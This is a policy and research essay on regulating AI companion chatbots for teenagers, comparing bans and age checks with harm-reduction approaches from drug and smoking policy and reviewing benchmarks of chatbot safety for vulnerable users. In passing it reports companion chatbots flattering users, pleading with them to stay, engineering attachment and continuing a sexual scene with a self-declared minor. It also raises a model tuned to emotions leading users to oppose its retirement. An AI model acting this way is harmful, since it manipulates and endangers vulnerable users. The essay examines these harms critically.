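The law professor Gaia Bernstein makes the fullest argument for a ban in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a Brookings Institution paper. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, but a software company usually doesn't have to, because regulators long assumed that software posed no comparable danger to health. Bernstein thinks research on screen time and social media has discredited that assumption. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor. Bernstein therefore argues that companies should have to show that companion chatbots are safe before putting them on the market,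 and that they shouldn't test them on children in the meantime.

Bernstein distinguishes three kinds of harm. Some chatbots encourage self-harm or sexual roleplay with minors, which better safeguards can address. Many also foster attachment by flattering users, remembering their secrets and protesting when they try to leave. A law can prohibit those features too. But even an unmanipulative companion may take up hours in which a teenager would otherwise learn to handle disagreement and embarrassment with other people. Only keeping teenagers away from companions addresses this third harm directly, and it also reduces the other two.

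Bernstein bases the case for age limits on evidence that adolescents are more susceptible, rather than on the argument, often made by supporters, that children can't give meaningful consent. The parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop early, while those that govern impulse control mature only in the mid-twenties. This argument also applies to people over 18, and Bernstein suggests that other duties on companies could protect young adults.

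Bernstein would not exempt isolated teenagers from a ban, citing early research suggesting that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the practice they need. On this view, a ban most helps the users who seem to gain most from chatbots. Companies also cannot fix the problem alone, because a firm that makes its companion less absorbing will lose users to its rivals.

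A simple rule is also easier to enforce than a judgement about each child. Apple and Google could remove apps that break the rule from their American stores, wherever the developer is based, and payment companies could refuse to handle the apps' payments. Some teenagers would still use the apps, but Bernstein's aim is to change what most companies do, and a ban makes excluding minors the default. Rules with an exception for parental consent are weaker, since minors routinely get around parental controls and companies have little reason to stop them.

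Some of the evidence is weaker than Bernstein makes it sound. The claim that heavy use increases loneliness relies on research by MIT and OpenAI that couldn't show which caused which. Bernstein also reports that the time 15-to-24-year-olds spent with friends fell from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024, but most of that fall came before ChatGPT existed. These objections don't undermine the argument about the burden of proof, which requires only that nobody has shown companions are safe for teenagers, not proof that they cause harm. There is also no proof that the most vulnerable users benefit most.

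Bernstein would rather call these bans "recalls", because a company could return to the market with a safer product. The US Food and Drug Administration sends back more than a third of drug applications for changes, and most that companies resubmit eventually succeed. The comparison is flawed because, as Bernstein acknowledges, no agency has the authority to recall companion chatbots or approve their return. The bills also define the banned product by its simulation of companionship. A company could comply by removing the companionship, which may be the whole benefit for isolated teenagers, but not by proving that it helps them.

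### The case against

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts that suicides and violence linked to chatbots show a need for regulation, but objects to methods borrowed from social media. Blanket bans, Ambrose argues, cut children off from useful tools, and checking everyone's age inconveniences adults and makes companies collect more personal data. Ambrose also opposes limits on time and content, and warns that dozens of different state laws would be hard to comply with and might still fail to protect children.

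Ambrose would put parents in charge. When setting up a phone or computer, they could switch on a "child flag" that tells apps and websites the user is underage, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Companies would offer clearer parental controls, and regulators would set specific rules for conversations about suicide.

With a flag, adults wouldn't have to take a selfie, and parents would have to set it only once per device. But it would protect only children whose parents switch it on, and the most isolated teenagers may not have parents who would. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers. Parents mentioned general-purpose assistants about as often as teenagers did, but companion platforms only about half as often. The two groups came from different families, so the study can't show how many parents didn't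 know their own child used a companion. But it suggests parents may overlook the products that worry legislators most.

Part of the dispute is about which chatbots a ban should cover. Ambrose argues against banning chatbots for all minors, and OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares such a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18. OpenAI adds that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. Bernstein could accept all of this, because a ban on companion chatbots need not restrict help with homework. Assistants that do both are harder cases, since a teenager may ask ChatGPT for help with algebra and later talk to it about a breakup.

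The effect of a ban on isolated teenagers is still disputed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 teenage users have plenty of friends. An AI companion gives each of them 1 unit of wellbeing but takes away 2 through lost time with other people. The other 100 are isolated, and each gains 10 units with an expected harm of 6. A ban would leave the first group 900 units better off and the second 400 worse off, so it would do more good than harm overall but make every isolated teenager worse off. If the expected harm to isolated teenagers were 12, the ban would help them too. Bernstein in effect holds that the harm is high, and Ambrose that the benefits are worth keeping, but neither has the data to show it.

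An isolated teenager who evades an age limit by registering as an adult keeps the benefit of 10 but loses any protections designed for minors. If the expected harm then rises from 6 to 11, the net benefit is minus 1. The teenager would have been slightly better off with no access, and better off still with a protected version for teens.

### Regulating the role a companion plays

Another proposal would regulate chatbots according to the role they play instead of who uses them. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract 8,207 interactions with AI companions from posts on seven Reddit forums, and grouped them by the chatbot's role. Friends accounted for 36% and romantic partners for 31%. The rest included coaches, therapists, guardians and soulmates. They suggest that regulators set stricter requirements for roles with a high potential for emotional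 dependence, such as romantic partner. These might include independent audits and a clear way for users to leave.

Restricting risky roles would cover adults, whom age limits miss, and still let a teenager use a study coach. But the study's results make it hard to say which roles are risky. Romantic partners were often associated with mood changes and strong attachment. Signs that a chatbot was disrupting someone's daily life, such as damage to relationships or work, were more frequent with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%). A regulator might therefore start with romantic partners if it was worried about attachment, or with coaches if it was worried about people's jobs and friendships.

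These percentages are based on an AI model's interpretation of what people chose to post, so they can't show that one role is more dangerous than another. Users can also change an assistant's role, for example from coach in the morning to partner at night, so a company would have to monitor intimate conversations to know which rules applied.

### When a companion disappears

Any new restriction affects people who already rely on the product. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises research in which users experienced the change as their companion's death and described grief and betrayal. The following month, Replika's maker restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. When another app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, some users also spoke of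 a death, and others tried to recreate their companion on a different service.

OpenAI has twice withdrawn GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed it on August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI had safety reasons for preferring the newer model, though neither withdrawal was an age limit. The company said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", and it had already rolled back one update to GPT-4o for flattering users too much.

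Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it as a creative partner said losing it without notice was a "huge blow" to business. Wu examined 61,846 posts over eight months. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it. Posting peaked around the final retirement, so two weeks' notice didn't prevent distress or anger. However, this time users also knew the model wasn't coming back.

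Both studies measured what people said in public. They didn't measure anyone's mental health before and after losing GPT-4o, or compare people who lost it with similar people who didn't. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and users who weren't very upset had little reason to post under a protest hashtag. The studies show that some users were deeply upset, but not how many or for how long.

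The protests also don't show that GPT-4o was good for these users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. Similarly, a patient's plea to keep taking an opioid doesn't show whether the patient is getting real relief, is dependent, or both.

Teenagers' accounts of losing access are similar. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts, probably written largely by 13-to-17-year-olds. The researchers paraphrase one user as saying that an app had helped with their mental health but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Some users wanted sexual content blocked and sensible limits set, but wanted to keep the comfort and creative play. Other posts support Bernstein. One user had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact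 with people for a chatbot, and another had a panic attack on finding the site down. A chatbot also continued a sexual scene after a user said they were underage. The search favoured posts about attachment and distress, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are.

### How far the comparison with stopping a drug holds

As with opioids, it may be right to keep new users away but wrong to cut off existing users suddenly. Bernstein argues for acting quickly because more people become attached with every month of delay. A legislature could address both concerns by closing companion apps to new teenage users immediately and giving existing ones time to leave.

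Character.AI's shrinking daily limit was a kind of taper that lasted 27 days. If the two-hour limit had fallen by 10% of the original amount each month, as in a slow opioid taper, it would have taken ten months to reach zero. Nobody knows whether teenagers need nearly that long, and a slow taper prolongs whatever harm the chatbot is doing. But software makes it easy to cut users off abruptly. Bernstein counts it as an advantage that a company can disable a harmful feature remotely, without the user doing anything, but Replika's users lost their companions the same way.

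Returning to a chatbot after a month away can't cause an overdose, as returning to opioids can. Losing one doesn't cause opioid withdrawal, although it may cause panic or despair. But chatbots may be harder to replace. A doctor can usually switch a patient from one opioid to another using a conversion table, whereas for some users no other model is the companion they lost. Their loss may be closer to bereavement than to opioid withdrawal, and reducing use gradually wouldn't necessarily make it easier.

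The evidence is also far thinner than it is for opioids, because the studies of GPT-4o measured posts rather than outcomes such as overdoses and suicide attempts. Character.AI's age limit offers a way to get better evidence, because in November 2025 it cut off 17-year-olds but left 18-year-olds with full access. Researchers could compare loneliness, sleep, time with friends and emergency care over the following months among regular users just under and just over 18. Teenagers who lied about their age would blur the comparison, as would younger users who regained access when they turned 18. It would still give the first direct estimate of how the ban affected the users who relied on the product most.

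## Harm reduction: keeping access while lowering the danger

Some people, such as teenagers who get onto Character.AI with a false age, carry on with a risky activity whatever the rules are. Harm reduction aims to make the activity less dangerous for them. *Harm Reduction*, a philosophical critique of the term, contrasts this approach with abstinence policies, which aim to get people to give the activity up.

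### Origins and principles

The practice is about a century old. *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* traces one of the first examples to 1926, when Sir Humphrey Rolleston, president of Britain's Royal College of Physicians, proposed treating opium addiction with morphine or heroin. To control an outbreak of hepatitis B, Amsterdam's health authorities set up one of the first needle exchanges in 1984, under pressure from a drug users' association, the Junkies' Union. HIV gave other countries a reason to follow. According to *The impact of citrate introduction at UK syringe exchange programmes*, Britain's exchanges reflected the view that stopping the spread of HIV mattered more than preventing people from injecting. *Community Pharmacy Needle Exchange Programme* reports that 105 countries had harm reduction in their national policies by 2022.

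Hawk, Coulter and colleagues (2017), in *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings*, interviewed 23 patients and 17 staff at an American HIV clinic and described six principles:

- Humanism: treat patients with respect and without moral judgement.
- Pragmatism: accept that nobody's health habits are perfect, and don't assume that abstinence is the goal.
- Individualism: fit the care to each patient.
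- Autonomy: leave the final choice to the patient.
- Incrementalism: count any improvement as progress.
- Accountability without termination: hold patients responsible for their choices, but don't dismiss them for failing to meet a goal.

A staff member described a woman who injected drugs every day. A clinician told her that if she could remember to inject, she could remember to take her HIV medicine first. She began doing so, and the virus fell to undetectable levels.

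Under the first principle, clinicians should also assume that a harmful habit benefits the patient in some way, and weigh that benefit against the harm. Opioid dose limits did not account for that benefit. After 2016, some American doctors stopped treating pain patients whose doses were above the new thresholds, which the last principle rules out.

### Substitutes for heroin and fentanyl

A person addicted to heroin starts to feel withdrawal within hours of a dose and can't know how strong the next one will be. Methadone and buprenorphine are longer-acting opioids that hold off withdrawal and come in known doses. Both carry risks, and too much methadone can stop a person's breathing.

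People are much less likely to die while they are taking these drugs. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* pooled 19 studies and found 11.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year during methadone treatment, compared with 36.1 when people were out of treatment. If treatment caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death a year for every 40 people treated. The Carlat Report's *Opioid agonist treatment and decreased mortality* summarises a later review of nearly 750,000 people, in which those taking either drug died at less than half the rate of those taking neither.

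The gap is at least as wide among people who have just left prison, one of the groups at greatest risk. *Opioid-related treatment, interventions, and outcomes among incarcerated persons* describes a study of 16,453 people by Degenhardt and colleagues. In the first four weeks after release, people in treatment died at an annual rate of 8.8 per 1,000, compared with 36.7 per 1,000 for those out of treatment.

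Some of these differences probably have other causes. A person may leave treatment because their life is already in crisis, just as a doctor may taper a patient who is already in trouble. *Risk of opioid overdose during buprenorphine treatment for opioid use disorder* reduces this problem by following the same 8,676 people in Rhode Island day by day. Their overdose risk was 61% lower on days covered by a buprenorphine prescription, though some of that gap may arise because people let prescriptions lapse during their worst weeks.

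Critics object that harm reduction enables drug use and that a temporary measure may become permanent. On the second point, *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk* calls an end to drug use the ultimate goal of the Dutch programmes. Amsterdam's services ranged from clinics that tolerated continued drug use to clinics for people ready to detoxify, and users could move between them. But setting a date for everyone to stop treatment would be dangerous. Potts notes that in the large review, death rates were six times higher in the four weeks after people stopped treatment than during it. For many people, staying on methadone indefinitely is safer than coming off it by a set date.

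Few people at the highest risk stay on methadone or buprenorphine for long. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* (Kleinman, Larney and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,882 people in Ontario who had gone to an emergency department with an overdose in the previous year. Half started methadone and half started buprenorphine combined with naloxone. Within a year, 5.6% of the methadone group and 7.1% of the buprenorphine group had died. The median length of treatment was 25 days on methadone and 16 days on buprenorphine. Only 50 of the 375 deaths happened during that first course of treatment, partly because people spent so little of the year in it.

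The study had no untreated group, so it can't show how many deaths either drug prevented. It does suggest the drug that looks safer during treatment may not save more lives. People on methadone had more overdoses during treatment than people on buprenorphine, but fewer of them died over the year. *Population-Level Health Benefits and Harms Associated With Buprenorphine/Naloxone vs Methadone* reached a similar conclusion with a model of patients in British Columbia. Time in treatment affected the results more than the risk of dying during it did.

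### Relaxing the rules on methadone

If staying in treatment matters this much, strict rules that make it harder can lead to deaths. Most methadone patients in the United States have had to collect their dose in person every day, which is hard to combine with a job. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the federal government let states allow up to 28 days of take-home doses for stable patients and 14 for less stable ones. It made the change permanent in 2024.

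In *Investigating heterogeneous effects of an expanded methadone access policy*, Allen, Krawczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 851 people who started methadone in Rhode Island in spring 2019 with 397 who started in spring 2020. The share who stayed in treatment for six months rose from 43% to 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They also searched for groups that did unusually well or badly. They first predicted how likely each 2020 patient was to stay, using the 2019 patients and the average change between the two years. They then searched combinations of traits, such as age, sex and recent arrest, for the group that differed most from the prediction. A search this wide will always find a group that seems to stand out, so the researchers shuffled the 2019 and 2020 labels 1,000 times and searched again each time. They kept only groups that stood out more than nearly all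 the groups found in the shuffled data.

Two groups passed this test. Among people who hadn't finished high school and had been arrested in the past month, the share who stayed in treatment rose from 13% to 88%. Among white or Hispanic men who used heroin or fentanyl and had recently been arrested, it rose from 17% to 59%. Both groups are at high risk of dropping out and overdosing, which fits the idea that the most vulnerable gain most from easier access. But the 2020 figures are based on only 8 and 22 people. The share of new patients with a recent arrest also fell from 27.5% to 11.1%, so those arrested in 2020 may have differed from those arrested earlier.

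The search found no group that did significantly worse, but that isn't strong evidence that none did. Among Black patients, the share who stayed fell from 41% to 21%, but only 57 were studied across both years, too few to rule out chance. After adjustment, women also appeared somewhat less likely to stay, though this could also be chance. The study had no comparison group that went through the pandemic under the old rules, so it can't show that the policy caused any of these changes.

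### When the drugs reach other people

Patients may also sell take-home doses or give them away. *The nature of methadone diversion in England* says that large doses and take-home prescriptions are strongly associated with diversion, and that official British guidance recommends that patients take their dose under supervision. However, Allen and colleagues cite national data in which overdose deaths involving methadone stayed level after the American rules changed, while other opioid deaths rose.

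British Columbia took a larger risk with its "safer supply" programme, which began in 2020. Doctors could prescribe opioids such as hydromorphone to people who would otherwise buy street drugs, and many patients took the pills home. In the *BMJ* in 2024, Slaunwhite and colleagues reported that people who received these opioids were 61% less likely to die in the following week than similar people who didn't. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues compared the province with others and found that opioid hospitalisations rose by about a third after the policy began, but found no clear change in deaths.

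Both findings could be true. The pills may have protected the people who received them, while some reached people who would not otherwise have used opioids. Fentanyl was also spreading unevenly across Canada, so the comparison between provinces is far from conclusive. In February 2025, amid concern about diversion, the province began requiring patients to take these drugs in front of a health professional. That should reduce diversion, but it also brings back the daily trips that make people give up on treatment.

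### E-cigarettes for smokers with mental illness

Nicotine is addictive, but smoke causes most of the harm, so e-cigarettes offer smokers a less harmful way to get the same drug. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a review of evidence up to January 2026, estimates that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine patches or gum.

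People with mental illness smoke more and find it harder to quit. *Efficacy of e-cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Baggio, Bruggmann and colleagues, 2025) covers 239 people on psychiatric medicines from a larger Swiss trial. Everyone received counselling, and about half, chosen at random, also received free e-cigarettes. After six months, tests confirmed that 30.8% of the e-cigarette group had stayed off tobacco, compared with 14.8% of the others. This is good evidence that e-cigarettes can help vulnerable smokers. It doesn't show that they gain more than other smokers, because the researchers couldn't reliably identify participants without psychiatric problems and so didn't report their results separately.

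All of those participants wanted to quit. *E-Cigarette Provision to Promote Switching in Cigarette Smokers With Serious Mental Illness* (2022) tested e-cigarettes on 240 smokers who had tried to quit before but didn't currently want to. Half received free e-cigarettes for eight weeks. By the second week, this group was smoking 7.5 cigarettes a day, compared with 18.1 in the other group, and about a fifth had stopped smoking. By week 13 they still reported smoking less, but carbon monoxide levels in the breath, which indicate how much smoke a person inhales, no longer differed between the groups.

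Caponnetto, Pratt and colleagues (2026), in *Latest developments in the use of e-cigarettes by people with schizophrenia*, help explain why. About 80% of the people given e-cigarettes also kept smoking, and the share rose to 91.7% by week 26, after the free supply had ended. Caponnetto and colleagues, some of whom ran the trials they review, conclude that people need continuing support as well as a device, which is plausible, although the trial didn't test it.

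Switching from smoking to vaping can be dangerous for patients with schizophrenia who take clozapine, an antipsychotic drug. Tobacco smoke makes the body break down clozapine more quickly, so after the switch the same dose can build up to toxic levels and cause sedation or seizures. Quitting outright would have the same effect, so the answer is to monitor clozapine levels rather than keep the patient smoking.

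Indefinite use is a more serious objection to e-cigarettes than to methadone. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) reports that 54% of people who use e-cigarettes to stop smoking are still vaping after six months. Nobody yet knows the long-term effects. Vaping for years probably leaves someone better off if they would otherwise have kept smoking, but not if they would have quit nicotine altogether.

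### Antidotes and safer conditions

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose by pushing the opioid off the receptors in the brain that slow breathing. Walley and colleagues studied 19 Massachusetts communities that had trained drug users and their families to give it. In the *BMJ* in 2013, they reported that, compared with periods without training, overdose death rates were 27% lower where a modest number of people had been trained and 46% lower where many had. But someone else has to give the naloxone, so it does little for a person who uses drugs alone.

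Naloxone has also prompted the best-known version of the argument that safety measures encourage risk. If an overdose is less likely to be fatal, people may take more drugs. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared American states before and after laws made naloxone easier to get, and found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no fall in deaths. But another team of economists, Rees and colleagues, found that similar laws reduced opioid deaths by about a tenth.

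Emergency visits are a poor test, because someone revived with naloxone may go to hospital when they would otherwise have died. The laws are also a poor measure of how much naloxone reached drug users, and many states passed them just as fentanyl was arriving. The Massachusetts study is more direct because it tracked training, but it wasn't randomised either.

Even if people do take more risks, the antidote can still save lives. Suppose it lowers the chance that an overdose is fatal by a share *s*. Deaths rise only if the number of overdoses grows by more than

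*s* / (1 − *s*).

If naloxone prevents 40% of overdose deaths, overdoses would have to increase by two thirds to cancel the benefit. None of these studies suggests an increase of that size.

Other measures make the conditions of drug use safer. Needle exchanges give people clean syringes so that they don't share infected ones. Hawk and colleagues cite a systematic review in which exchanges reduced HIV transmission cost-effectively, and research showing that they connect people with other medical and social services. In Amsterdam, people who made full use of both methadone and needle exchange had a lower risk of HIV and hepatitis C, although they may also have been more careful in other ways.

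At supervised consumption sites, people inject their own drugs with staff nearby who can respond to an overdose. This protects people who would otherwise inject alone. After Vancouver opened such a site in 2003, overdose deaths within 500 metres of it fell by 35%, compared with 9% in the rest of the city. According to Hawk and colleagues, such sites also increase entry to detoxification treatment and haven't been shown to increase disorder nearby.

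Some measures protect users and the people around them without requiring the user to do anything. Single (1996), in *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy*, describes bar glasses that break into fine particles instead of sharp pieces, so that fights cause fewer injuries.

### When harm reduction does better than a ban

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people use a street drug and each loses a net 20 units of wellbeing a year. If strict enforcement got half of them to stop, at no loss to themselves, and the rest carried on as before, the total loss would be 1,000 units a year. If all 100 instead switched to a legal substitute that caused each of them a net loss of 4 units a year, the total would be 400.

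Harm reduction is therefore better in this example, even though each person would be better off stopping. That result depends on three conditions.

- **Many people will carry on anyway.** If enforcement got more than 80 people to stop, it would do better than the substitute.
- **A much less harmful form exists.** If the substitute cost each user more than 10 units, enforcement would do better.
- **People stay within reach.** If those who drop out return to the street drug, at least 63 of the 100 must stay on the substitute for it to do better than enforcement.

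If the substitute also attracted more than 150 people who would otherwise have taken nothing, their losses would outweigh its advantage. This is why diversion matters so much in British Columbia, and why e-cigarettes are a better idea for long-term smokers than for teenagers who have never smoked.

The case for harm reduction is stronger when a product helps some users more than it harms them, as opioids and chatbots may, because a ban would then leave those users worse off even if they obeyed it.

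### How far chatbots meet the conditions

A ban on companion apps would leave general-purpose assistants in place, and many people would keep talking to them about their problems. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites a survey in which 52% of American adults had used a chatbot, and says general-purpose assistants have become de facto mental health resources. Some users are also unlikely to be put off by risk. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Most didn't know what happened to the information they shared, but none wanted to stop.

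These people had already chosen to use chatbots this way. Casual users of a companion app might give it up easily, and a ban could stop many teenagers from ever starting. So the first condition probably holds for attached users and adults with few alternatives, but not for everyone.

It is less clear that a safer chatbot exists. The best evidence is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which members of the general public became less attached to a cooler chatbot than to a warm one and were no worse off. This suggests that a company could make a chatbot less habit-forming without taking away a lasting benefit. But that may not hold for people in distress, and although methadone appears to prevent deaths, no trial has shown that a redesigned chatbot prevents crises.

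Chatbots can meet the third condition more easily than clinics, because the man who talks to one every night is already in regular contact with it and doesn't have to travel. That contact is useful only if it can lead to someone who can help him. Kwesi and colleagues cite figures showing that about 60% of American mental health professionals have no openings for new patients, so a chatbot that refers him to a therapist may be sending him to a waiting list.

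### Proposals for safer chatbots

Kwesi and colleagues explicitly propose a harm-reduction framework. They don't expect companies that make general-purpose chatbots to take on the duties of a therapist. They want them to protect what users disclose, because several of the people they interviewed wrongly believed that medical privacy law covered their conversations. Their framework has three parts:

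- When a conversation turns to serious distress, the chatbot would say that it isn't a licensed therapist and offer a link to confidential crisis support.
- Companies would delete conversations after a short time unless the user chose to keep them.
- Outside auditors would check how companies handle sensitive data.

Deleting conversations by default suits the way people behave, since most of those interviewed had never changed their privacy settings. But it could conflict with other protections, because a chatbot that doesn't keep past conversations can't detect that someone has been getting worse for a month. Many people also value a companion because it remembers them. The researchers based the framework on interviews and haven't tested it.

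*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users wanted safeguards against chatbots replacing human contact, and a visible setting for how much the chatbot agrees with them. Those who most want agreement might choose the most flattering option. As with the bar glass, a safer default would protect people who never think about the setting.

Scarleteen's *False Friends*, a guide from a sex education website for young people, takes an approach familiar from drug services. It strongly advises against using chatbots for any reason, then tells readers who will use them anyway how to lower the risk. It advises them to keep sessions short, because safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, to check how a company handles complaints, and to hold off on paying for a subscription. This advice costs almost nothing to provide and reaches people whom a ban would miss, but it is hardest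 to follow when users are lonely or upset.

Companies could build much of the harm reduction into the product. A companion could accept "goodnight", where some now plead with the user to stay, and it could avoid claiming to miss or need people. At the end of a bad evening, it could help the man draft a message to his sister, which would keep him in touch with somebody who can come to his house. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer from the Partnership on AI, treats preventing harm and promoting wellbeing as parts of the same task. A companion designed this way could do both, whereas one that only added warnings might frustrate him without giving him anything better to do.

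The calculation for naloxone applies to these changes too. If a new design halves the danger of each hour of conversation but leads people to talk more than twice as long, the total danger rises. A company should therefore measure how much people use the safer version as well as how well it responds.

### The seller's incentives

The main difference from drug services is that the company that would have to reduce the harm also designs the product and may profit from heavy use. Needle exchange staff don't sell heroin and lose nothing if a visitor stops injecting. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) cites studies that found emotional manipulation and designs meant to maximise engagement in companion apps. Scarleteen argues that companies offering erotic chatbots make the most money from uncensored conversations, which conflicts with protecting their users.

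A company that charges a flat fee spends more on computing for a subscriber who talks all night than for one who talks for ten minutes, so more use doesn't always mean more profit. But the company gains if he never cancels, so it has a reason to make him attached even if it would prefer him to talk less. E-cigarettes are a closer comparison than needle exchange, because tobacco companies sell them as well as cigarettes. Regulators and independent researchers can test e-cigarettes without relying on the seller's word.

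*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on how chatbots and mental illness can reinforce each other, calls for transparent ways to assess users' vulnerabilities and for monitoring risks after release, even when a chatbot isn't meant for clinical use. Outsiders would need company data to do this well, since only the company can see which users talk for six hours a night and which stop coming back.

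Companion apps would also need a different measure of success from methadone clinics. A clinic that keeps more of its patients for six months is probably saving lives, but an app that keeps more of its users that long may be helping them or making them dependent, and it earns more money either way. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare how users of different designs sleep, cope and get on with other people.

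## Testing AI models on users of differing vulnerability

Following real users for months would be the best way to compare chatbot designs, but companies release new models too quickly for that. Before a release, developers test a model on written questions or simulated users, and many combine the results into one safety score. Differential-impact evaluation tests a system separately for different kinds of user, because a model that is safe for most people may still be dangerous for someone who is isolated or suicidal.

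### How one average hides harm to a minority

Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers go to people in ordinary health and 5% go to people who are severely depressed. The company updates the model and checks what share of its answers are safe.

| Users | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary health (95% of answers) | 98% | 99.5% |
| Severely depressed (5% of answers) | 80% | 60% |
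| Everyone | 97.1% | 97.5% |

The overall score improves even though depressed users now get twice as many unsafe answers. A developer who saw only the bottom row would release the update.

Splitting the score helps only if the test includes enough vulnerable users. In a test of 1,000 answers with these proportions, only 50 would go to depressed users, and a 20% failure rate among them would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Testers therefore need to make vulnerable users a much larger share of the test than they are of the population.

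Averaging over different kinds of question causes a similar problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests that produces one overall score. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Three are saturated, meaning models score too close to the top to be distinguished, and the fourth combines different kinds of harmful behaviour into one number. Two models with the same overall score may therefore fail in different ways.

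### The same answer, judged for different people

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues tested how much a safety score depends on who receives the advice. They collected Reddit posts about health and money, and used AI models to pick out requests for advice and turn them into general questions that anyone might ask. Two of the researchers then chose 48 questions, six on each of eight themes such as managing debt.

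For each theme, people with postgraduate degrees and experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems, such as chronic illness, heavy debt and a lack of support. Each profile covered 14 facts about the client, and the researchers kept the best three at each level.

The researchers gave the questions, without any personal details, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The ratings took into account how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. o3 rated the answers once with no information about the user and again with a client's profile.

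Without a client's profile, the judge scored the answers at about 5, or "safe". With a profile, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability but 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4 and the score for financial advice hardly changed. Advice to put every spare dollar towards a credit card debt, for instance, may suit someone with savings but could harm a diabetic who would skimp on insulin to follow it.

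People often mention something about themselves when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment with more realistic questions. For each theme, 100 regular chatbot users ranked the 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked them by how much they mattered for safe advice. The researchers added the top one, three or five facts to each question and collected new answers.

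These details raised the score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the clients. Either the models made too little use of the facts, or five facts are too few to describe someone with many problems at once. Using the professionals' ranking instead of the users' made no significant difference, largely because the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. People apparently intend to mention what matters, though they may not do so in practice.

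The main weakness is that no experts checked the judge's ratings. An AI judge that has just read a list of someone's troubles might give any answer a lower score, whether or not it would hurt that person. The experiments also tested only single answers, but in a real conversation a model could ask about the client's health in its next message. Kempermann and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the result than in its size. The result is good evidence that a score for a generic user can't be used as the score for a highly vulnerable one, but it doesn't show how many people such advice would harm.

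### What models do with information about the user

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models far more information. Their PENGUIN benchmark has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario combines a question with a profile of up to ten facts about the user, such as age, job, mental health and mood. Adding the profile raised the average score of six models from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, an improvement of 43.2%.

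The profiles probably made the answers safer, but the score exaggerates the improvement. The score is the average of three ratings, for sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user's situation. A model that has read the profile can easily do better on the third rating without giving safer advice.

Real users rarely supply a full profile, so a model may need to ask for details. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept images on 5,181 scenarios, each with a photo, a question and a user profile hidden from the model. In one, the photo shows baklava and the user may have a nut allergy. The models answered immediately, without asking for more information, 86% to 99% of the time. Without the profile, none scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any of the 12 areas tested. Models that reason at length before answering were no better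 at detecting missing information.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which tests whether models act on what they know about a user. It matches 157 profiles of people with medical conditions or criminal records with 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people but could be dangerous from the person in the profile, such as a pregnant person's order for beer. A model passes if it refuses. The 18 models tested refused 18.6% of the time on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the time.

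In and colleagues also tested 429 of these requests with the profile of a healthy person with no criminal record, to check that models weren't refusing everything. The models fulfilled 81.6% of them. But the benchmark never tests whether a model helps a *vulnerable* person with something they need. A model would score 100% on both measures if it refused every request from anyone with a medical condition or a criminal record and fulfilled every request from everybody else.

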